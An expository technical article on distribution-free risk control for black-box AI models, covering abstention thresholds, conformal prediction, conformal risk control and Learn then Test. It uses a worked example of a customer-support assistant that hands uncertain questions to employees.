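# Risk control for black-box AI models: guarantees from calibration data alone

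## What does it mean to control a model's risk without looking inside it?

A risk controller is a procedure that determines what happens to each output of a predictive model. It may pass the output on, replace it with a set of possible answers, or send the case to a person or another model. The aim is to keep the average harm from bad outputs below a limit that the user sets in advance. Many controllers need only black-box access, meaning the operator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see its weights, activations or internal probabilities. To obtain a statistical guarantee, the operator checks the model's performance on past cases with known right answers and uses the results to decide how cautiously to treat future outputs.

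Suppose a software company answers customers' questions with an assistant that runs on another firm's language model. The company sends text to the model and gets text back through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For each question, the company can send the assistant's answer to the customer or hand the question to an employee. The owner wants no more than 5 in every 100 customers to receive a wrong answer.

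### The parts of a controller

The owner first needs a loss, which is a number (usually between 0 and 1) that measures how bad one output was. The simplest loss is 1 if the customer receives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so a handover has a loss of 0. A finer loss might assign 0.2 to an incomplete answer and reserve 1 for advice that wipes the customer's data. The risk is the expected loss over the cases the system will receive. In this example, the risk limit, α, is 0.05.

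Each answer also gets a score, which is any number that ranks outputs by how trustworthy they seem. The company could ask the model the same question ten times and take the share of replies that agree, or ask the model how sure it is. A threshold, λ, turns the score into a decision. The customer gets the answer if the score is at least λ, and an employee gets the question if it is lower. Withholding an output and using a fallback instead is called abstention. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe this arrangement as a predictor combined with a rejector. In symbols, if s is the score, the loss L(λ) is 1 when s ≥ λ and the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected loss, R(λ) = E[L(λ)], and the owner wants the lowest λ for which R(λ) ≤ α.

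Nobody can compute R(λ) directly, because it is an average over customers who have not written yet, so a calibration set stands in for them. It might hold 500 past questions with the assistant's answers, which employees have marked right or wrong, and none of which were used to build the model or the score. Marking the answers is the expensive part, but the owner can't limit how often the assistant is wrong without it. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, describes an abstention threshold that needs only unmarked prompts, but that threshold limits how often the system refuses to answer.

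"Fewer than 5% wrong" can refer to all cases or only to the answered ones. Suppose 1,000 customers write in and the assistant answers 600 of them, 45 wrongly. The joint error, the share of all cases that are both answered and wrong, is 4.5%, which is within the limit. The error among answered cases is 45 out of 600, or 7.5%, which is over it. The owner's limit of 5 in every 100 customers applies to the joint error. The joint error is also easier to control, since a stricter threshold can only lower it. A stricter threshold can raise the error among answered cases if the extra abstentions remove mostly right answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) therefore handles the error among answered cases with a separate method, Learn then Test, which checks many thresholds and certifies some of them.

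Abstention is one way to be cautious; a prediction set is another. If the assistant's job were to sort complaints into twelve kinds of fault, the controller could return "billing or login" where a single label would be too risky. The loss is then 1 if the true label is missing from the set. Keeping the risk below α means that the set C(X) for a new case X contains the true label Y with probability at least 1 − α, a property known as coverage:

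P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with photographs of fox squirrels, where harder pictures get longer lists of candidate animals. The probability is an average over all pictures, so the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it may not hold for a particular picture or kind of picture.

### When past cases resemble future ones

All of this depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of random variables exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent because each draw changes what is left.

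The company can make its calibration cases exchangeable with the remaining ones by choosing them at random. Suppose it has a backlog of 10,000 questions, draws 500 at random for employees to mark, and lets the controller deal with the rest. Every question was equally likely to be drawn, so the two groups are exchangeable, however strange or lopsided the questions are. The draw can't ensure this for questions that arrive next month. For those, the company has to assume that customers will keep asking the same sorts of questions about the same product.

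Suppose the company calibrates on last year's questions but has since rebuilt its billing system. Customers ask about menus that did not exist last year, and the assistant confidently describes the old ones. The order of the questions now matters, because high-scoring wrong answers are concentrated at the end of the sequence. The 5% limit is guaranteed only for questions like last year's. Such a change is called distribution shift, and it comes in several kinds with different remedies.

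Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that only the calibration and deployment data have to share a distribution, while the model's training data can come from anywhere. The guarantee therefore holds even if a company doesn't know what data its supplier trained the model on. The shared distribution can have any shape, which is why statisticians call such guarantees distribution-free.

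### What "model-agnostic" can mean

Researchers like to call these methods model-agnostic, and the word runs together three claims that are worth pulling apart.

Conformal prediction, the family of methods that builds prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, assumes nothing about the model's design, according to the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The model can be a linear regression, a neural network with billions of parameters, or one that fits the data terribly.

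The score also need not be a correct probability. An assistant's score of 0.9 need not mean that 90% of such answers are right, because the controller only compares scores with a threshold it has chosen using real outcomes. If the company squared every score, a threshold of 0.8 would become 0.64 and every customer would be treated as before. It helps if the score ranks cases well. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the best rule for accepting and rejecting a classifier's predictions sets a cutoff on expected loss. A score that ranks cases by expected loss is enough to build that rule.

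The remaining claim, that the controller needs no access to the model's internals, concerns the interface and doesn't follow from the other two. In the introductory example of Angelopoulos and Bates, the score of a candidate label is one minus the probability that an image classifier assigns to it. The coverage guarantee holds even if those probabilities are badly wrong, but the procedure can't run without access to them. Similarly, Bates and colleagues write of a "black-box predictor" in the sense that nobody needs to understand it, but they build sets of diagnoses from a classifier's estimated probability for each one.

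Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) observed in *API Is Enough* that conformal methods had a reputation for being model-agnostic, but the versions for language models typically needed logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes the probability of each next piece of text. Their method doesn't use logits, and it mostly outperformed the logit-based methods they tested it against on question-answering tasks. *Taming Variability* (2025) controls general losses in black-box language models, also without token-level probabilities, and so satisfies all three claims.

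### How much of the model the owner can see

At the lowest level of access the API returns one text per question. The company then has to get its score from the text alone, perhaps by showing question and answer to a second model that has learned to spot wrong answers. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, built such an outside judge, which scores an answer in a single pass. (It is possible to manage with even less. As Hendrickx and colleagues describe, a rejector can screen inputs before the model sees them, and it then works with any model whatsoever. It often performs worse, because it can't learn from the model's actual mistakes.)

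The next option is to sample several replies to the same question through the same API. The company pays for every extra reply, but the samples show how much the answers vary. *SAFER* (2025) used a score based on how much the replies agree to control the error of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, without its logits.

Token probabilities are the next level up. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes Google's version, which returned logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives. The top level is activations and weights, which are the intermediate values inside the network and the parameters it learned in training. Usually, only the developer or someone running an open-weight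 model on their own machines can see all of them.

Authors name these levels differently, though none of the four sources cited here treats access to probabilities as black-box. Dobriban calls access grey-box when the API also returns an output's probability. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same label for logprobs combined with limited access to activations. *UQLM* (2025) and the survey *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classify methods that use token probabilities as white-box.

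An owner would be unwise to count on getting logprobs, the log probabilities a model assigns to tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided any, and Google provides them only for the 20 most likely tokens. *SIRF* (2026), a study of content moderation, had to leave Claude, Doubao and GLM out of a comparison because it could not rank their outputs by confidence without logprobs. Providers can also stop offering logprobs in newer versions. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs but the newer models did not. A company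 whose score depends on token probabilities could therefore lose its controller in a routine upgrade. A score that uses only text would still work, but the company would have to calibrate again because the new model makes different mistakes.

### Validity and usefulness

The guarantee can hold even when the score is arbitrarily bad because its validity comes from calibration, which keeps the risk below the limit. The model and the score determine how useful the result is, meaning how often the assistant answers or how small a prediction set is.

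Suppose the assistant would get 20 of every 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, leaving aside the small correction for a finite calibration set. If the score is pure noise, a fifth of the answers will be wrong however many questions the system answers, so it can answer only 25 in 100 before the joint error reaches 5%. If the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the system can answer 85, of which 80 are right and 5 wrong. Both systems satisfy the same guarantee, as would one that never answers, which has a joint error of zero. But the system with the noisy score leaves three quarters of the questions to employees, and one in five of the answers it gives customers is wrong. The limit on joint error permits this because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer.

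Prediction sets behave the same way. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the score is random noise, the set becomes a random selection of labels, large enough to contain the true one as often as promised but useless. They also calibrated an existing toxicity detector on harmless comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, so that it would flag no more than 10% of harmless comments in future. At that setting, it caught 70% of the toxic ones. Calibration would guarantee the 10% limit even for a much worse detector, but it doesn't guarantee the 70% detection rate, which was measured for this particular detector.

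*SAFER* makes the same distinction for language models. Changing how it measures uncertainty affects the size of its sets but not the risk guarantee. Anyone assessing a risk controller therefore needs to know both the limit it meets and the share of cases it still handles at that limit, because knowing the limit alone is nearly useless.

### Origins

The practice of refusing some cases to improve accuracy on the rest began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, and returned to this trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule rejects a character when no class has a probability of at least 1 − t, where t is a chosen threshold. The rule rejects as few characters as possible for a given error rate, but Dalitz (2009), in *Reject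 Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, notes that this assumes known probabilities and can fail when they are estimated. Conformal prediction removed the need for correct probabilities. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed it between 1996 and 1999. In 2002, Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou added the version with a separate calibration set, which is now the most common. Its guarantee covered one kind of error, a prediction set that omits the true answer. In 2021, Bates and colleagues extended the guarantee to any loss that cannot grow as the set gets larger. In their medical example, missing a stroke could therefore count as a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan as a loss of 0.1. Their guarantee allows a small probability, δ, that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit. *Conformal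 Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead bounded the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets and future cases.

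## How does calibration data bound the average loss of any model?

The owner of the software company could pick the lowest threshold at which the assistant would have answered no more than 25 of the 500 marked questions wrongly, or 5%. This threshold will do slightly worse on new questions, because the owner chose it for doing well on those 500. If no two scores tie, the joint error on new questions averages 5.2%. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this by adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to the calibration set. The company may then tolerate only 24 wrong answers, and the average falls to 4.99%.

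### The rule

Number the marked cases from 1 to n and write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss that case i would have incurred at threshold λ. A larger λ always means more caution, whether that is more abstention or larger prediction sets. No loss may exceed a fixed bound B (which is 1 for a 0/1 loss), and no loss may rise as λ rises. The most cautious setting must also keep every loss at or below α, as handing over every question does. (A technical condition, right-continuity, guarantees that a smallest passing λ exists. A finite list of thresholds has one anyway.)

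Let R̂(λ) be the average of the n calibration losses at λ. The rule picks the least cautious λ for which

(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

If no λ passes, the controller uses the most cautious setting.

Suppose the company has only 99 marked questions and the owner accepts a joint error of 10%. The left-hand side is then the number of failures plus one, divided by 100, where a failure is a question that the assistant both answers and gets wrong. It stays within 0.10 if there are at most 9 failures. To find the threshold, the company lists the wrong answers from the highest score to the lowest and sets λ just above the tenth score. Nine wrong answers then get through, and any lower threshold would let in the tenth. The right answers don't affect λ, though they do determine how many customers get an answer.

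### Why the bound holds

Suppose a new customer sends question 100, and imagine that an employee marks the assistant's answer to it too. With all 100 cases marked, no correction would be needed. Let λ* be the lowest threshold at which at most 10 of the 100 cases are failures.

The company can't compute λ*, because it doesn't know whether the hundredth answer is right. But it can be sure of being at least as cautious. The unseen case adds at most one failure, so a threshold with at most 9 failures among the first 99 cases has at most 10 among all 100. The company's own threshold, λ̂, therefore can't be lower than λ*. For a general loss the same step reads

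(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ₊₁(λ))/(n+1) ≤ (n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1),

because the unknown loss Lₙ₊₁(λ) is at most B. Any λ that keeps the right-hand side within α keeps the left-hand side within α too.

Losses never rise as caution increases (monotonicity), and λ̂ is at least λ*, so the new customer's loss at λ̂ is no larger than at λ*.

What remains is to bound the loss at λ*, and this is the job of exchangeability. The value of λ* depends on which 100 cases there are but not on their order. Given those 100 cases, the new customer's question is equally likely to be any one of them, and at most 10 of them are failures at λ*. The chance that it is a failure is therefore at most 10%. Altogether,

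E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ*)] ≤ α.

This argument doesn't depend on how the model or the score works. It needs n+1 loss curves, one for each case, that never rise and are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The company must not tune the score on the same 99 questions, because they would then look better than the hundredth and the cases would no longer be exchangeable.

### Split conformal prediction as a special case

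Split conformal prediction, the version with a separate calibration set, is the same rule with a particular loss. Its score s(x, y) is higher the worse a candidate answer y fits a case x. The prediction set contains every y whose score is at most λ. The loss is 1 if the set misses the true answer, which happens exactly when s(X, Y) > λ, and 0 otherwise.

With 99 cases and α = 0.10, the rule again allows nine failures, so λ̂ is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. In general, λ̂ is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the standard choice in split conformal prediction. Suppose the company's model predicts repair times in minutes, and the score is the size of its error. If the 90th smallest error is 14 minutes, the company quotes each customer the predicted time plus or minus 14 minutes. On average, at least 90% of these intervals will contain the true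 time.

The more general rule is useful when a hit-or-miss loss is too crude. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the example of an output with very many parts, such as a high-resolution image, where requiring the set to cover every part is too strict. The share of parts that the set misses is a more sensible loss, and it never increases as the set grows.

### How close the risk comes to the limit

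The guarantee is only an upper bound, so it matters how much of the allowance the rule uses. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at least

α − 2B/(n+1)

under some extra conditions. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, the losses can't be negative, and at any λ fixed in advance there must be zero probability that a case's loss jumps there. Two losses then never jump at the same λ, so lowering λ raises the average loss in steps of at most B/n, and the rule stops close to the limit. For the 0/1 loss of split conformal prediction the gap is smaller still, at most 1/(n+1). (Obviously there must also be something to restrain. An assistant that answers everything and is wrong 2% of the time has a risk of 2%, whatever limit the owner sets.)

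Tied scores break the jump condition. If the score is the number of agreeing replies out of ten, a dozen wrong answers may share the same score. One step down in λ could then raise the number of failures from 4 to 16, and the rule would have to stop at 4.

The original experiments, from 2022, agree well with the theory. In one, an image model called PraNet marked the pixels of polyps in pictures of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 pictures with α = 0.10 and measured the risk on the other 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean risk was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. In another, a classifier listed the kinds of object in MS COCO photographs, and the loss was the share of kinds it missed. With 4,000 calibration photographs and the same α, the mean was 0.0996 and the standard deviation 0.0052. Both means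 fall within the predicted ranges, which are 0.0980 to 0.10 for the first experiment and 0.0995 to 0.10 for the second.

For some losses, the rule can still be improved. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a selection procedure controls the risk. The test takes any n+1 cases, treats each in turn as the unseen one with the rest as the calibration set, and adds up the n+1 losses. A procedure that ignores the order of the cases keeps the risk within α for every exchangeable distribution if and only if this total never exceeds (n+1)α. In the example with 99 questions, the total is exactly 10, the most allowed, whenever the 100 cases include at least ten wrong answers and no ties. With graded losses the total is often below the limit, because the rule assumes the maximum loss B for the unseen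 case, whose actual loss at a cautious setting may be much smaller.

Their method computes the shortfall and spreads it over the cases, which gives a threshold that is never more cautious than the original. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with 50 calibration cases and a 15% risk limit. The mean risk rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average prediction set shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92. The method takes more computation because it has to consider every case that could arrive next.

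### What the average is an average of

The expectation averages over both the next question and the calibration set. If many companies each draw their own 99 calibration questions and then each serve one new customer, at most 10% of those customers receive a wrong answer. But a single company draws one calibration set and may use the resulting threshold for months.

If scores never tie and cases are independent, the possible error in that one threshold is easy to calculate. Consider the threshold whose true risk is exactly 10%. It produces nine or fewer failures among 99 random cases 46% of the time, and the rule then picks a threshold at least as permissive. So nearly half of all calibration sets lead to a risk above the limit, including about 6% that lead to a risk above 15%. The rest lead to a risk at or below the limit, and the average over all sets is 10%. The deployed risk typically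 differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points with 99 cases and by about 1 point with 999.

In the polyp experiment, too, the measured risk must have exceeded 0.10 in a good share of the 1,000 splits, since it had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114, although some of that spread comes from measuring on only 781 pictures. An owner who wants assurance about the specific threshold in use needs a guarantee with a failure probability δ. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), this requires a more cautious threshold and typically a larger calibration set.

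### Losses that can rise with caution

The proof relied on the new customer's loss being no larger at λ̂ than at λ*. This fails if extra caution can increase the loss. In the company's case, it can't increase the loss, because the owner limits the joint error and counts every handover as a loss of zero. If the owner changes either choice, the proof no longer holds.

Suppose the owner instead wants to keep the error rate among answered cases at or below α. This is the same as keeping the average loss at or below zero, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 − α, a right answer has a loss of −α, and a handover has a loss of 0. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that raising the threshold now moves the loss in opposite directions for right and wrong answers. Withholding a wrong answer lowers the loss from 1 − α to 0, while withholding a right one raises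 it from −α to 0.

Or suppose the employees make mistakes too, and the owner counts them. Handing them a question the assistant would have got right can then raise the loss from 0 to 1. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses such imperfect fallbacks. Its rule can exceed the limit by an amount of order log n / n. The result assumes that cases are independent and scores don't tie, that the fallback alone would meet the limit while the original policy would not, and that switching helps on average at every score level. If the fallback never fails, the loss is monotone again and the exact guarantee holds.

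Without monotonicity, the risk can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a counterexample in which the loss of each case at each setting is an independent coin flip that comes up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, except at the most cautious setting, where the loss is always 0. The rule takes the least cautious setting whose average calibration loss is low enough, and among many settings one will pass by luck. The new case's loss at that setting is independent of the calibration losses, so its expected value is still p. With enough settings, the risk therefore approaches p, which can be chosen as close to 1 as one likes.

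Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, showed that the amount by which the risk can exceed its limit depends on the number of settings relative to the number of calibration cases. If there are m bad settings, each with an average loss of p and a chance q of passing calibration, the risk is p(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ). With 99 calibration cases, a 10% limit and p = 0.2, q is about 0.27%. The risk is then 4.7% with 100 bad settings, which is within the limit, and 18.6% with 1,000, which exceeds it.

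The failure also occurs in a more realistic setting than coin-flip losses, when the quantity being controlled is the error among answered cases. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a distribution of independent cases for which a published method, Linear Expectation Constraints, exceeds its target. The method picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies the constraint on the calibration data.

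### Repairs

The oldest fix, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call monotonising, replaces each loss with the worst value it takes at the current setting or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious and is never smaller than the real loss, so the original guarantee applies. Monotonising works well if the original loss is nearly monotone, but it fails for the error among answered cases. Every right answer loses its credit of α, because the assistant would withhold that answer at some stricter threshold. Nothing is then left to offset the wrong answers or the imaginary extra case, so no threshold passes and the controller hands over every question.

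A milder version monotonises the average instead, so that a setting passes only if it and every more cautious setting keep the average calibration loss within the limit. The guarantee available in 2022 held only in the limit of infinitely many independent calibration cases, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* relies on it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for finite samples, assuming that losses change smoothly with the setting and that the selection procedure is stable when one calibration case is replaced by another. It applies the method to limit the share of false claims in answers to medical questions. But requiring every stricter setting to pass can be severe. If the error rate among answered cases is limited to 10%, one wrong answer among the nine highest-scoring calibration answers rules out every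 threshold low enough to include it.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the original proof into two steps. First, monotonicity makes the selection stable, meaning that leaving a case out of calibration doesn't increase the loss on that case. Second, stability gives risk control, and this step works for any loss. Suppose leaving cases out raises their average loss by at most β, compared with an ideal procedure that sees all n+1 cases. If the ideal procedure has a risk of at most α − β, the real one has a risk of at most α. The theorem assumes exchangeable cases and a selection procedure that ignores their order. For monotone losses, the original rule has β = 0, which recovers the original guarantee.

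For the error among answered cases, assuming no tied scores, β is at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K]/(n+1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one case is removed. K tends to be small if the score ranks answers well, because the running error rate then crosses the limit cleanly instead of hovering around it. The weak point is that E[K] depends on the unknown distribution. In the experiments, Angelopoulos estimated β by bootstrap, which means drawing artificial calibration sets from the real one, and there is no proof yet that this estimate is reliable. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90% on answered cases, the estimate was 0.006. The uncorrected rule landed just below 90% and the corrected one slightly above.

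Aldirawi and colleagues avoid having to estimate anything. They assume independent cases, a finite list of m settings, and a most cautious setting whose true risk is within the limit. The risk of the original rule then exceeds α by at most

D = B·√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2·√(2n·log(2m))).

Running the rule with the limit α − D brings the risk back to α, provided the most cautious setting also meets this lower limit. With B = 1 and 100 settings, D is 0.056 for 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 for 10,000. For the company's 99 questions, D is 0.18, which exceeds the 10% limit and makes the correction useless. They also proved that the original rule's worst-case excess shrinks only in proportion to √(log m / n), so a better proof would not make the correction much smaller.

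They tested the correction on object detection in MS COCO photographs, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. They set the risk limit at 0.33 and used 2,500 photographs for calibration. The corrected rule had a mean risk of about 0.31 and returned 8.7 detections per photograph, compared with 12.6 when the losses were monotonised. The uncorrected rule returned only 5.1, and its mean risk was still close to 0.33. So a loss that isn't monotone doesn't always push the risk well above the limit in practice, but the original proof doesn't guarantee control without monotonicity.

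Wang and colleagues point out that if the average loss exceeds its target by β, the error among answered cases can exceed its own limit by β/r, where r is the share of cases answered. The corresponding result in Angelopoulos adds β without dividing by r. If the assistant answers 60% of questions, an excess of 0.056 becomes 0.094, so an error rate limited to 10% could reach 19.4%.

Wang and colleagues therefore aim for no excess. Their method starts from an anchor, a threshold already known to be safe with some margin η, and lets in at most h calibration scores beyond it. The margin is the share of cases answered at the anchor times the difference between α and the error rate there. The guarantee holds if (1 − α)h is at most (n+1)η, apart from a small correction. If the company answers half its questions at the anchor with a 4% error rate, and the limit α is 10%, then η is 0.03. With 999 calibration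 cases, h can be 33, so the company can answer about another 3% of its questions. The method assumes independent cases without tied scores, and the company must fix the anchor, the margin and h before it looks at the final calibration set. It needs a separate set of marked questions to establish the margin, and that set has a small chance of being misleading.

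## How confident can one be in the threshold actually deployed?

Conformal risk control limits the risk only on average over calibration sets. Suppose the software company has 500 marked questions and the owner accepts a joint error of 10%. The rule then lets through 49 wrong answers, and if no two scores tie, the true risk at the resulting threshold has a 48% chance of exceeding 10%.

A guarantee with a failure probability δ covers the particular threshold in use:

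P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here R(λ̂) is the risk at the chosen threshold, averaged over future customers only, and the probability is over calibration sets. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, if many companies each calibrate once, at least 90% of them get a threshold with a joint error of at most 10%. The guarantee puts no limit on the risk at the remaining companies. In principle, the average over all companies could reach 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%, so this guarantee doesn't imply the one from conformal risk control.

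### The forerunner

The risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues give this guarantee for losses that never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. Their method uses an upper confidence bound on the risk, a number that lies above the true risk at any one fixed threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. The company starts at the most cautious threshold and relaxes it as long as the bound stays below α.

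The simplest bound adds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the calibration risk. With 500 cases and δ = 0.10, this adds 4.8 percentage points, so the company could tolerate only 26 wrong answers. For a loss of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend an exact binomial calculation, which allows 40, compared with 49 under conformal risk control. With a limit of 40, the joint error averages 8.2% and exceeds 12% for only about 1 calibration set in 400.

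A bound that holds for one fixed threshold can justify a search over many because the risk never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. Consider the threshold whose true risk is exactly 10%. The company can end up with a higher risk only by relaxing past that threshold, which requires the bound there to have come out below 10%. This happens with probability at most δ. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) notes that the procedure starts, like split conformal prediction, from a family of prediction sets that grow with λ. The argument fails if more caution can increase the risk.

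### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, removed the need for monotonicity by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, take "the risk exceeds α" as the null hypothesis. Rejecting it means certifying the setting.
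3. Compute a valid p-value for each hypothesis. A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a value of u or less is at most u.
4. Apply a multiple-testing rule that keeps the chance of even one false certification at or below δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting meets the limit. The company can therefore use the same calibration data to choose any of them, for instance the one under which the model answers the most calibration questions. If no setting is certified, the company must hand over every question.

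For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value,

p = min( exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) ),

where R̂ is the average calibration loss at the setting, Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent trials that each fail with probability α, and

h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The first term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The function h measures how far the calibration risk lies below the limit. When the two are equal, h is zero and the term is 1. For a fixed gap, the term shrinks exponentially as n grows.

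The second term comes from Bentkus's inequality. It is the binomial probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly α, multiplied by e (about 2.72). The factor e covers graded losses, which aren't binomial. The company's 0/1 loss doesn't need it, because a count of wrong answers is binomial.

At α = 0.10, 500 cases give these p-values:

| Calibration risk | Hoeffding term | Bentkus term | Exact binomial |
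|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (25 failures) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| 7% (35 failures) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Now suppose the company has 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.10. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so the company certifies only thresholds with p ≤ 0.001. Even if all 100 were bad, the chance of certifying any of them would be at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.10. Certifying every threshold with a p-value below 0.10 would not give this guarantee, because up to 100 bad thresholds would each have a chance to pass by luck. With the correction, a threshold with a calibration risk of 5% passes, but one with 7% fails, even with the exact binomial p-value.

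Bonferroni wastes much of the allowance δ here, because all the thresholds are tested on the same 500 questions and neighbouring ones differ on only a few, so their p-values tend to be small or large together. Fixed-sequence testing makes better use of δ. The company puts the thresholds in order, tests each at the full 0.10 and stops at the first one that does not pass. If it goes from strict to lenient, a threshold with a calibration risk of 7% passes even on the Hoeffding term alone, since every stricter threshold let through no more failures and so passed too. With exact p-values, the company can tolerate up to 40 failures, as many as under the rule of Bates and colleagues, compared with 29 under Bonferroni.

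The proof uses the first threshold in the order whose true risk exceeds the limit. The company can't certify any bad threshold without certifying this one, and the chance of that is at most δ.

This only works if the company fixes the order without looking at the calibration data. Otherwise, chance patterns in the data can determine which bad threshold is tested first. Suppose the company sorted the candidates by p-value and began with the smallest. If there were 100 bad thresholds with independent p-values, each with a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be more than 99.99%. Real thresholds are tested on the same data, so the chance would be lower, but δ would no longer bound it.

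For a score threshold, the natural order for testing is strictest first. When there is no obvious order, Angelopoulos and colleagues learn one from a separate part of the calibration data. One can also start testing from several points and divide δ among them, or use a graph in which each certified setting's share of δ is passed to its neighbours.

The amount of data affects how much the choice of rule matters. In one experiment with 4,000 calibration photographs and a 50% limit on the average share of false labels, fixed-sequence testing returned a median of six labels per photograph and Bonferroni returned five.

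### Independent cases

These proofs need cases to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Suppose the calibration set and all later traffic are copies of one randomly drawn question. The cases are exchangeable, since reordering copies changes nothing, and the average guarantee of conformal risk control holds. But 500 copies carry no more information than one question. If the assistant gets 20% of all questions wrong, there is an 80% chance that the calibration set contains no errors, in which case the test would certify a system with a risk of 20%.

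A milder version can easily occur, for example when an outage leads 200 customers to ask nearly the same question on the same afternoon. The company then has far fewer than 500 independent cases, so its p-values will be too small.

### Wrong answers as a share of what?

So far the limit has applied to the joint error. A system that answers 20% of cases and gets half of them wrong has a joint error of 10%, which meets the owner's limit, but its error among answered cases is 50%.

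The right target depends on whom the errors harm. The joint error suits an owner who counts complaints per 1,000 customers. If customers act on the answers without checking them, the error among answered cases matters more, and is probably what most people understand by "at most 10% wrong".

The error among answered cases can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, because it is a ratio. Let A be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let L be the loss of the answer. The joint error is E[AL], and the error among answered cases is E[AL]/E[A]. The ratio rises if a stricter threshold reduces E[A] by a larger proportion than E[AL]. For example, if an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and a stricter threshold then withholds 20 of the right answers, the error among answered cases rises from 10% to 12.5%.

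Learn then Test can handle this because it does not require monotonicity. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the p-value from only the answered cases. If a threshold lets through 300 of the 500 answers and 20 of those are wrong, the p-value for a 10% limit is the chance of at most 20 failures in 300 trials with a 10% failure rate, about 0.03.

The order of testing matters, though, because a very strict threshold leaves few answered cases and so provides little evidence. If all k answers are right, the p-value is 0.9ᵏ, which stays above 0.10 until k reaches 22. A sequence that began at the strictest threshold could therefore stop at the first step and certify nothing. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 answered cases.

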